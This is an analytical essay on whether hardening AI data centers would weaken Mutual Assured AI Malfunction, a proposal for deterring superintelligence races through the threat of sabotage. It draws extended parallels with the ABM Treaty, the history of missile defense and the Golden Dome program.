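# Whether defending AI data centers undermines deterrence by sabotage

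## Deterring superintelligence projects by the threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping rival states, chiefly the United States and China, from racing each other to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Its premise is that each state can disable the other's AI projects, and would probably rather do that than let the other get decisively ahead. If both governments understand this, neither has much reason to race. Sabotage here means any deliberate disabling of a rival's AI project, from covert tampering to missile strikes. The main target is compute, meaning the AI chips on which developers train and run their models and the data centers that house those chips.

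Owners of data centers have ordinary reasons to protect them. In March 2026, for example, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But the proponents of MAIM ask states not to fortify their AI data centers, because MAIM works only if rivals can disable them. This raises the question of whether protecting data centers would endanger the peace that the threat of sabotage is meant to keep.

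Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the proposal in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

### Why a rival's lead causes alarm

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. They distinguish this from the present practice, where AI assists human researchers. Recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two states are six months apart. At an ordinary pace of progress, the trailing state has roughly what the leader had half a year ago, which is uncomfortable but bearable. If the leader then hands its research to thousands of AI copies working at machine speed, six months might hold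 several years' worth of progress, and the gap in capability would become enormous. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei on turning a temporary lead into a durable one, and OpenAI's Sam Altman on doing a decade's research in a year or a month.

A state with such a gap could design new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, and think that sole possession of superintelligence might end nuclear deterrence. Strategists call the result a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. Rivals and even allies would also fear that the leader might lose control of what it had built, because humans would supervise very little during a recursion.

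Nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is attainable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a large gap between rivals may never open, since progress may stay gradual and whoever is behind can steal the leader's model, which is a set of files. But the decision to sabotage depends on what leaders fear, and Patell and Guest point out that a government could start a preventive war over an advantage that was never technically possible.

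Promises do little to calm that fear. A promise of restraint is convincing only if a government would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gain from dominance could far exceed any damage to its reputation. An aggressive state would therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it had its advantage. Intentions can also change because new people take office or the temptation grows. Patell and Guest analyze these problems formally and still think reassurance can help. Rivals will be unsure whether the advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether it would use it to crush them, so a modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep them from going to war.

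### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a threatened state would act before its rival's project matured, and they arrange its options as an escalation ladder. The state would first use espionage to find out what the rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that the finished system performs poorly and its makers cannot easily tell why. If that proves too weak, the state can turn to open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. The higher rungs are physical strikes on data centers and then wider hostilities.

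States have used the lower rungs of the escalation ladder before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, US cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of the German bomb project in the Second World War. All of these campaigns targeted weapons programs, and none of the target states had nuclear weapons that could reach the saboteur when the campaign began, whereas the United States and China each have nuclear weapons that can reach the other.

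Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to expect states to escalate anyway. Intelligence services routinely spy on rival technology and cyber commands prepare attacks on it, so preparations can begin before anyone has won the argument about superintelligence. AI projects are also vulnerable. Frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a determined power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that believes its survival is at stake may also come to see sabotage as the cautious option.

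### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which either side could suffer a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. This ability to retaliate is called second-strike capability. Missile submarines provide it, since an enemy cannot expect to find and sink them all at once. MAD is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack through the threat of retaliation, even though retaliating would not stop the first missiles. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a country that mines its harbors can deter an invasion by sea without threatening to retaliate, if the invader expects the mines to sink its fleet.

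MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program and describe it as preemption, in which a state disables a project that looks like an imminent threat before the project harms anyone. They therefore dismiss the objections that MAIM lacks a secure second strike and that victims could not tell who had attacked them. A builder whose training run is sabotaged loses the money it spent on the run whether or not it can identify the attacker.

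Under a threat of denial, unlike one of punishment, a state has little more to lose by defying than by obeying, since it loses its program either way. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND raised this objection early, and Hendrycks and Khoja quote it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, that this would slow its research, and that its defiance would reveal its aims to everyone else. This partly answers the objection, but it also makes the deterrent only as strong as the odds that sabotage works. If sabotage is nearly certain to succeed, racing wastes a fortune, but if it works half the time, a government that badly wants superintelligence may take the risk.

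Defense changes those odds. Active defense stops an attack under way, for example by intercepting a missile, jamming a drone's signal or removing an intruder from the network. Passive defense limits the damage an attack can do, through hardening (such as a concrete roof), burial, dispersal, concealment or spare capacity (such as a second data center that can take over the first one's work). Both are also forms of deterrence by denial, aimed at the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney sketch such a policy for the United States, in which the country would harden AI development, keep rivals uncertain about its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines.

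### The argument against fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fortifying data centers is costly and unwise, and that even rumors of it can cause alarm. They want "formal understandings" to rule it out, and they cite as precedent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja make a milder request, that states avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". They also argue that if a state refuses transparency, is undeterred by milder sabotage and hardens its facilities, it reveals its intentions to rivals, who may justifiably consider stronger measures.

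Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not favor MAIM and would much prefer an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development. But they also ask whether governments could agree early on to keep data centers out of bunkers and off submarines, since any regime that relies on watching and interfering with AI projects has to be able to reach the data centers.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

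1. Restraint between AI rivals depends on their projects being vulnerable to sabotage.
2. Defenses reduce that vulnerability, or seem to.
3. Reduced vulnerability makes racing or early attack more likely.
4. So defenses undermine stability.

The first premise is open to doubt, because governments can hold back for other reasons. They may fear losing control of their own AI, or doubt that superintelligence is coming. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders are holding back because they doubt that superintelligence is coming, fortifying a data center in Texas does not remove their restraint, although it might help convince them that it is coming.

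The words "or seem to" matter in the second premise because a rival decides based on what it believes about a site. A bunker that would fail under the first bomb could still provoke an attack if the rival's analysts overrated it, and it would give its owner no protection.

The third premise contains two dangers that need not occur together. First, a state whose compute is safe has less to lose by sprinting. That harms race stability, the condition in which neither side gains by a rapid buildup or a sprint for dominance. Second, a state that sees its rival fortifying data centers may decide to strike before the work is finished. That harms crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by attacking first. A defense that could be built instantly would create only the first danger, because the second arises from the time construction takes, during which the project can still be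 attacked.

The third premise can also be reversed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, as part of a plan for avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board). They state that the plan is not meant to win the race. The logic is again deterrence by denial. An attacker gains little from striking compute that survives the strike, and a government that can withstand the loss of a few data centers is under less pressure to retaliate immediately. On this view, protecting compute makes war less likely, and the exposed data centers that MAIM requires invite attack.

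### Whether there is any deterrence to undermine

All of this assumes that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, which many critics doubt. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or uncertain. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and visible to the victim in advance, whereas AI progress is gradual and no single step obviously justifies a war. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder to do reliably than its proponents acknowledge.

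Some analysts also doubt that the United States or China would carry out the threat. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says it "just isn't credible", because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a small strike could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that the United States seemingly has no way of knowing that an incoming long-range Chinese missile carries a conventional warhead. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an ostensibly harmless activity. But they allow that leaders might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

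Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to notice and respond. They also argue that norms can shift, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that vague threats can deter. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

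That last example weakens their argument. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, from the 2018 US nuclear posture review, as a reason China would hesitate to attack an American AI project. If vague American threats protect the grid, they may well protect the data centers too, in which case the saboteur would back down. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that any race to superintelligence carries the danger of a panicked attack, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal.

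Some of the disagreement over MAIM comes from uncertainty about whether it is a forecast or a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the default regime, which states will fall into whether they like it or not, and they deny advocating attacks. In a Time op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents predict that it will become the default and then say what the United States "must make clear" to its rivals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund tells policymakers to implement the strategy. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred forecast and recommendation. One defender of the proposal, commenting under their essay, conceded that it could have been clearer. The defender's factual claim was that states can already watch and cripple each other's large AI projects, and the recommendation was that they preserve that mutual vulnerability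 as the technology changes.

The request not to fortify data centers is part of the recommendation, and it is hard to reconcile with the forecast. A state that expects sabotage by default will normally want to protect itself, so its data centers will stay vulnerable only while protection is too expensive or somebody enforces a ban on it. The same commenter noticed this problem and suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data center.

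In December 2025, Delaney estimated the probability of the forecast's three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months. If both happen, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives roughly 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, and they vary considerably with the level of sabotage. A reader who replied to Delaney's essay thought lower-level sabotage was about 95 percent likely and direct strikes about 20 percent likely.

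Delaney's estimates also depend on how well the United States protects its compute. The second premise fails if attacks cannot cause a six-month delay, and Delaney lists hardened underground data centers and training spread across many sites among the reasons to doubt the third premise. Early fortification would therefore lower the 25 percent estimate. Delaney concludes that people who would rather see the United States race than live under MAIM should want hardening, while people who prefer MAIM should want remote sites and less than the tightest cybersecurity.

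A one-in-four chance weakens the case against defenses but doesn't eliminate it. If no deterrence exists, a bunker can't undermine it, and the owner still gets whatever protection the bunker offers against terrorists or a third country. The danger of early attack is harder to discount, because a frightened government might attack before a bunker is finished even if the threat of sabotage had never restrained anyone.

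## The argument against missile defense before the ABM Treaty, and its record

The 1972 treaty that MAIM's proponents cite grew out of an argument that American officials and physicists made in the 1960s, when anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems were becoming feasible. An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. The officials and physicists argued that if one country built an ABM system, the other would build more weapons, leaving both poorer and no safer, and that in a crisis the defense would make a first strike more tempting.

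### How a shield over cities could backfire

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff asked President Johnson to start deploying their own, Nike-X, which would protect 25 cities at a cost of $10 billion over ten years. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued against them at a meeting with the president in Austin, Texas, on December 6. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) records his reasoning.

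McNamara started from second-strike capability, which he called assured destruction. In his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) estimated that 400 warheads of about a megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He also said that security depends on assuming a "worst plausible case". The argument about defenses relies heavily on that assumption, because a Soviet planner who assumes the worst will expect American interceptors to work well, even if American engineers privately doubt it.

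If the United States defended its cities, Soviet planners would have to estimate how many of their warheads could survive an American first strike and then get past the interceptors. If too few could, the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent, and McNamara thought it "inconceivable" that it would accept this. It would add missiles and warheads until it could do as much damage as before, and the United States would have to expand both its ABM system and its offensive forces in response. McNamara expected this to continue for two decades and cost each side more than $30 billion, leaving neither better off.

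The official edition of the notes withholds the casualty estimates behind this prediction, but a copy on a private website, *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), includes them. By these estimates, if the United States built the $10 billion system, the Soviets did not react to it and the Americans struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens and 15 million Americans would die. McNamara believed that Soviet planners wanted to be able to kill about 80 million Americans in that situation. He told Johnson that they would hardly accept 15 million, because their security depended on responding.

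Those estimates also imply that missile defense is dangerous in a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 warheads and one side can intercept 200. If the undefended side strikes first, 800 warheads get through and the defense barely matters. If the defended side strikes first and destroys 800 warheads on the ground, it can intercept the remaining 200 and escape almost unharmed. A mediocre defense therefore helps a country much more when it strikes first than when it is struck first. Both governments can work this out, so in a bad enough crisis the defended side is tempted to strike first, and the undefended side is tempted to fire before it loses its missiles.

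McNamara made part of this case publicly in a San Francisco speech on September 18, 1967. He said a heavy American system would push the Soviets to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He called this the action-reaction phenomenon. *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, quotes a passage in which McNamara extends it to "realistically potential actions". New missiles take years to build, so a cautious government will not wait to see whether the other side's defense works.

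McNamara announced in the same speech that the United States would nonetheless build a lighter ABM system, called Sentinel, to defend against a small Chinese attack. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair. Time's *The ABM* attributes Johnson's decision at least as much to domestic politics as to foreign threats, and repeats a joke that Sentinel was a defense against Republicans.

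The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe made the technical case against Sentinel in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Its long-range interceptors had to meet warheads in space, where there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones. An attacker could therefore surround each warhead with balloons and clouds of fine wire that looked much the same on radar. It could also blind the radars by exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude. These countermeasures cost little compared with the interceptors they use up, so Garwin and Bethe expected even China to be able to defeat the system.

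The argument depends on that difference in cost. If interceptors had been cheaper than the warheads they stopped, the Soviets could not have cancelled out an American defense. General McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, said in Austin, while arguing for a new missile, that $2.5 million of American spending on offense could cause the Soviets to spend $80 million on defense. McNamara replied that he had been making the same point about ABMs.

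### The case for defending people

In June 1967 Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara explained the argument over lunch. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin answered that the unreasonable growth of offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than ABMs did. He was still shocked that McNamara had recommended offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones. He said he would discuss limits on offense and defense together, and McNamara replied that he had meant both all along.

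Earlier that year, Kosygin had told British officials that he understood how one side's defenses stimulate the other to develop new offensive weapons. But he objected to blaming this on a government that protects its citizens, and he thought that if every country could perfect its defenses, nuclear war would be neutralized and people could live in peace.

The Joint Chiefs had more practical doubts. Their chairman, General Wheeler, told Johnson that nobody could predict confidently how the Soviets would react, and that any reaction would divert resources the Soviets needed elsewhere. If they split their missiles' payloads into several smaller warheads, they would lose explosive power and be less certain of their targeting. Wheeler thought Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McConnell added that Soviet defenses had not been a complete waste, since the United States had spent heavily to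 be sure of penetrating them. McNamara conceded that "we have over-reacted," but maintained that the Soviet defenses had saved no Soviet lives.

Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who later popularized the acronym MAD as an insult, made the fullest public case for defense. His April 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*, quoted at length in *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), used McNamara's own estimates for a war in the mid-1970s. According to those estimates, 120 million Americans would die without missile defenses. A system costing $10 to $20 billion could reduce that to between 10 and 40 million, if the attacking forces stayed the same size. Brennan thought the economy might then recover within five to ten years, but might never recover if more than half the population died.

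Brennan and McNamara disagreed about the condition on the size of the attacking forces. McNamara was sure the forces would grow, while Brennan wanted a bargain to prevent it. In *For the ABM*, Brennan (1969) proposed that both countries build massive defenses rather than more offensive weapons. The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* quotes his view of the common interest: "we may both prefer live Americans and live Russians". He also thought assured destruction was morally intolerable as a permanent arrangement. In 1971 he compared it to letting each superpower plant nuclear mines under the other's cities, which no voter would recognize as providing for the common defense.

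McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, replied that Brennan's estimates left out how leaders think. Real politicians would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. That is a good reason to doubt that a leader would ever start a war relying on an imperfect defense. But it also weakens McNamara's prediction of an arms race, which follows only if planners demand far more destruction than it takes to deter leaders. If ten bombs are enough to deter Washington, the Soviet Union can still deter it after the United States builds Nike-X, and does not need to restore its ability to kill 80 million people.

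Boylan and his co-authors had a reply about the danger of a first strike that McNamara's side never properly answered. A country that can intercept warheads over its cities can presumably also intercept them over its missile fields. If both countries do so, neither can disarm the other by surprise, and neither has to rush to strike first. This is persuasive once both sides have finished building their defenses, but much less so while one side is ahead, and in the 1960s nobody could say how long that would last.

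Both camps could agree on protecting missile silos. In Austin, McNamara listed the defense of America's own Minuteman missiles first among the sensible uses of a limited ABM system. Interceptors around a silo preserve the owner's ability to retaliate but don't protect its cities from retaliation, so they give the other side no reason to build more weapons. Time reported in 1969 that Bethe, though a critic of Sentinel, accepted this use of short-range interceptors. In March of that year, President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly defend silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *New FAS Statement Opposing ABM* (1969) opposed Safeguard as piecemeal deployment of the same system, while Brennan supported it but complained that it would protect missiles when it should protect people. The original argument therefore allowed some targets to be defended, and whether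 it applies to AI data centers depends partly on whether they are more like cities or silos.

### What the treaty allowed and banned

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It banned missile defenses covering a country's whole territory, and any groundwork for them. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with a radius of at most 150 kilometers and no more than 100 interceptors. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM systems, and transferring any ABM systems to other countries. Each side would check the other's compliance mainly by satellite.

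A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose the silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and completed its Safeguard site there in 1975. It closed the site within months because Congress no longer thought it worth the money.

According to the treaty's preamble, limiting missile defenses would do a great deal to slow the buildup of offensive weapons and would make nuclear war less likely. This prediction follows from McNamara's argument that defenses drive the buildup of missiles. A companion agreement, signed the same day, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

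The treaty is an awkward precedent for MAIM for two reasons. First, it did not limit passive defense, so both countries could still harden their silos, hide submarines and dig shelters for civilians, and they did all three. A ban on hardening data centers would go well beyond anything the superpowers agreed to in 1972. Second, the United States gave up little. Congress had little interest in expanding Safeguard, so the system would probably have stayed limited without the treaty, while the Soviets had both defensive and offensive missiles in full production.

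### What the Moscow system provoked

The United States did react to the Soviet defenses around Moscow, as the officials responsible said at the time. Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance told the Austin meeting that the Pentagon had gone ahead with Poseidon, a new submarine missile, as one way to ensure that U.S. missiles could penetrate an ABM system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum from McNamara to Johnson, lists Poseidon and the new Minuteman III as hedges against Soviet ABMs. Both missiles carried several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target.

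The American response was enormous compared with what the Soviets had built. The Moscow system had about 60 interceptors, far too few to stop the hundreds of simple warheads already on American submarines. Wheeler had also pointed to a second system, spreading across much of the Soviet Union, that "might have ABM capabilities", but it turned out to be a defense against aircraft. The United States was therefore arming itself partly against a missile defense that did not exist, as one would expect from planners who assume the worst. This is the best historical evidence that apparent defenses can provoke a rival as much as real ones.

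But multiple warheads also let the military cover many more targets without paying for more missiles, which would have been true even if Moscow had been undefended. The treaty created a rough test of how much each motive mattered. Once it had capped the Moscow system, a country that wanted multiple warheads only to overwhelm interceptors could have stopped adding them. The United States kept adding them, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in the mid-1970s. Each side had a few thousand strategic warheads around 1970 and more than 10,000 by the late 1980s. The forecast in the preamble was wrong, at least in its simple form, though the numbers might have been higher still with unlimited defenses.

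Britain is a clearer case. It wanted to be able to destroy Moscow, but it had so few Polaris missiles that 60 interceptors were a serious obstacle. In the 1970s British engineers developed an upgrade called Chevaline, which gave up one of the three warheads on each missile to make room for decoys and protected the other two against nearby nuclear explosions. It cost about £1 billion and entered service in 1982. Britain would have had little reason to build it if Moscow had had no defenses. Chevaline also suggests that a thin defense matters most to a country with a small arsenal, although Britain responded by adding decoys, not warheads.

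The largest buildup of the period had causes other than missile defense. The Soviet Union went from a few hundred intercontinental missiles in the mid-1960s to around 1,500 by 1972, while the United States had no working ABM system and stopped its own force at 1,054. The usual explanation is that Soviet leaders wanted to catch up, especially after they had to back down in the Cuban missile crisis. The earlier American buildup did not depend on a Soviet defense either. Krepon quotes McNamara advising Kennedy in 1962 to work out what any reasonable person would call enough and then buy twice as much.

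Critics concluded that action and reaction explained very little. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the idea a "portentous tautology", since almost anything a government does can count as a reaction to something. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, observed that the Soviets built up whether the Americans built up or slowed down. These are fair criticisms of the idea as an explanation of the whole arms race, but they don't apply to Poseidon or Chevaline, where the decision-makers named the defense they meant to beat.

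### From the Strategic Defense Initiative to the end of the treaty

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed to make nuclear missiles obsolete with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that included weapons in space. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, predicted that SDI would never protect the whole country but would still set off a major expansion of the arms race. SDI never did protect the whole country, but the predicted expansion did not happen. The Soviet nuclear stockpile peaked around 1986 and then shrank, and the superpowers agreed to large reductions in 1987 and 1991.

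SDI was never deployed, so it is a weak test of what a working shield would have done, but it did have effects. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons but failed because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. Soviet designers also began work on countermeasures, including a glider that would separate from its rocket and maneuver toward its target at many times the speed of sound, below the path that interceptors in space were meant to cover.

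After the Cold War, American interest in missile defense shifted to stopping small attacks by countries such as North Korea. In 1997 negotiators tried to preserve the ABM Treaty by agreeing on a line between shorter-range theater defenses and ABM systems, but the agreement never took effect. According to Garwin (2000), the Clinton administration's planned national system would in theory stop "four or five 'or a few tens'" of warheads. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The United States has since installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California.

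Russia answered the next day by renouncing START II, an arms control treaty that would have eliminated multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia had made its ratification conditional on the ABM Treaty's survival, so the link is clear. It could now keep heavy missiles that START II would have eliminated. These missiles are dangerous in a crisis because an attacker can destroy many warheads by hitting one silo. Yet Russia's total number of warheads kept falling for years, under new treaties in 2002 and 2010. Soviet missiles were wearing out, and Russia could not afford to replace them all. Someone who believed the action-reaction argument would not have expected arsenals to shrink after the ABM Treaty ended.

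In March 2018 President Putin unveiled several unusual weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed torpedo of intercontinental range and Avangard, a descendant of the glider from the 1980s. He presented them as Russia's response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, but the designs support his explanation, since there is little reason to send a warhead under the ocean or around the world at low altitude except to avoid defenses. But Russia could already have overwhelmed the 44 American interceptors with ordinary missiles, so its leaders were either preparing for a much larger American system or seeking publicity, and quite possibly both.

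The effect on China is harder to isolate. In 2002 China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, so a few dozen interceptors could plausibly threaten its ability to retaliate after a first strike. Chinese officials objected to American missile defenses for years, and China later took steps one would expect from a government worried about interceptors. It put multiple warheads on some of its missiles, and in 2021 it tested a glider on a partly orbital path that could approach the United States from the south, away from most American warning radars.

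But the main Chinese buildup came long after the United States began deploying missile defenses. Satellite images revealed some 300 new missile silos in 2021, more than 15 years after the first interceptors went into Alaska, and the American system had grown only slowly during that time. The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and will have over 1,000 by 2030. Chinese planners also have to worry about a war over Taiwan and about accurate American missiles that could destroy silos. Xi Jinping also wants a military that matches the country's status. Beijing has not explained the expansion. American defenses probably contributed to it, but no public evidence shows how much.

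The record doesn't test the claim about crises, because no country with a strong missile defense has confronted a nuclear rival that lacked one. The fear that the defended side would strike first, or that its rival would panic, still rests on the logic McNamara used in 1966. The evidence about arms races is better, and it mostly concerns modest changes in weapons. Governments that face a defense look for ways to overcome it, often before the defense works.

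### Golden Dome

The largest American missile defense effort since SDI is now under way, at least on paper. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, and the original aim was to stop missiles from major powers as well as rogue states. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), the program's most contentious part is a fleet of satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. Striking that early avoids Garwin and Bethe's objection, because the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But satellites circle the Earth, so only a few are near any given launch site at a given moment. Scoles notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the necessary constellation does not yet exist.

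The Pentagon says Golden Dome will cost $185 billion and protect all Americans, while the Congressional Budget Office puts the cost at $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). As of early October 2026, Congress had not passed the bill meant to fund the system in 2027. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the head of the program has warned it would likely end without additional money. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, think the money would not save it.

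The program's purpose has also become less clear. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defense against rogue states and against decapitation, meaning an attack on the country's leaders. This is more modest than a shield for everyone, and the difference is crucial to McNamara's argument, since he expected the Soviets to offset any system that protected the whole population. By his reasoning, a system that only protects the president long enough to order retaliation strengthens deterrence and leaves Russia and China able to retaliate.

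Russia and China may not wait to find out which one they are facing. In May 2025, less than four months after Trump's order, they issued a joint statement calling Golden Dome deeply destabilizing. Golden Dome cannot have caused China's silos or Russia's exotic weapons, which came before it, but it gives both governments a reason to keep building. The number of interceptors in orbit could in principle grow from a few hundred to many thousands, and Chinese planners have to decide now how many missiles China will need in the late 2030s. If Congress then cancels the program, the United States could face the larger arsenals without the shield.

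## Whether a data center resembles a city or a missile silo

Cold War strategists generally thought it was dangerous to defend cities but safe to protect the weapons a country would retaliate with. Applying this rule to AI requires deciding whether a data center is more like a city or a missile silo. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it like a city when they cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent for leaving data centers unfortified. Analysts at RAND who want to protect American compute treat it more like a missile silo.

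A data center in the middle of an AI project is worth billions of dollars and may also be producing a weapon, so neither comparison fits well. A city is valuable but threatens nobody, and a missile threatens others but is no use to its owner in peacetime. A rival could want to destroy the data center to hurt its owner or to stop the weapon, and defending it affects those two motives differently.

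### Exposed compute as a hostage

Under MAD, each government restrains itself because its population is at the other's mercy. The city reading gives exposed compute the same role:

1. A state will not bid for dominance if it expects the bid to cost it its AI projects.
2. It expects this only while a rival can reach its compute.
3. Shielding the compute removes the expectation.
4. So shielding frees the state to race, and its rival must either race too or attack before the shield is finished.

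If this is right, a concrete roof over a data center in Texas has the same fault as the interceptors McNamara did not want around American cities. The roof would kill nobody, but it would let the United States do something that China can currently prevent by sabotage.

But compute makes a poor hostage. Holding a city hostage works because nobody gains much by destroying it. Soviet leaders had no use for a ruined Chicago, so American presidents could trust that Chicago was safe as long as they held back. Destroying a rival's data centers is useful because it sets back a competitor. A government with exposed compute therefore can't be sure that good behavior will protect it, and if it expects sabotage whatever it does, it may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja try to solve this by tying the threat to especially risky activities, above all recursion, and having states keep discussing where the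 limits lie. A rival could still sabotage an ordinary project and call it a recursion. Fear of retaliation would be the main thing stopping it, but MAIM is supposed to work without that fear.

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a country can reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable, but only if they believe they could hurt it badly enough to keep it from misbehaving. A few nuclear warheads can do that much damage, but losing a training run is a far milder punishment. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough, because the industry is large, partly redundant and mostly privately owned.

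In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think this extra hostage is unnecessary. He expects that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single strike or build a perfect defense against its missiles. New AI weapons would only add to "the condition of mutual hostages that already exists". Moving all its compute under a mountain would do little to free a state from that condition, because its cities would still be exposed to nuclear attack.

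MAIM's proponents reject Fearon's premise because they think sole possession of superintelligence might end nuclear deterrence. Comparing a data center to a city therefore depends on a very strong claim about what superintelligence can do. Someone who finds that claim far-fetched has no reason of their own to object to a fortified data center, but they should still care whether Chinese or American leaders believe the claim.

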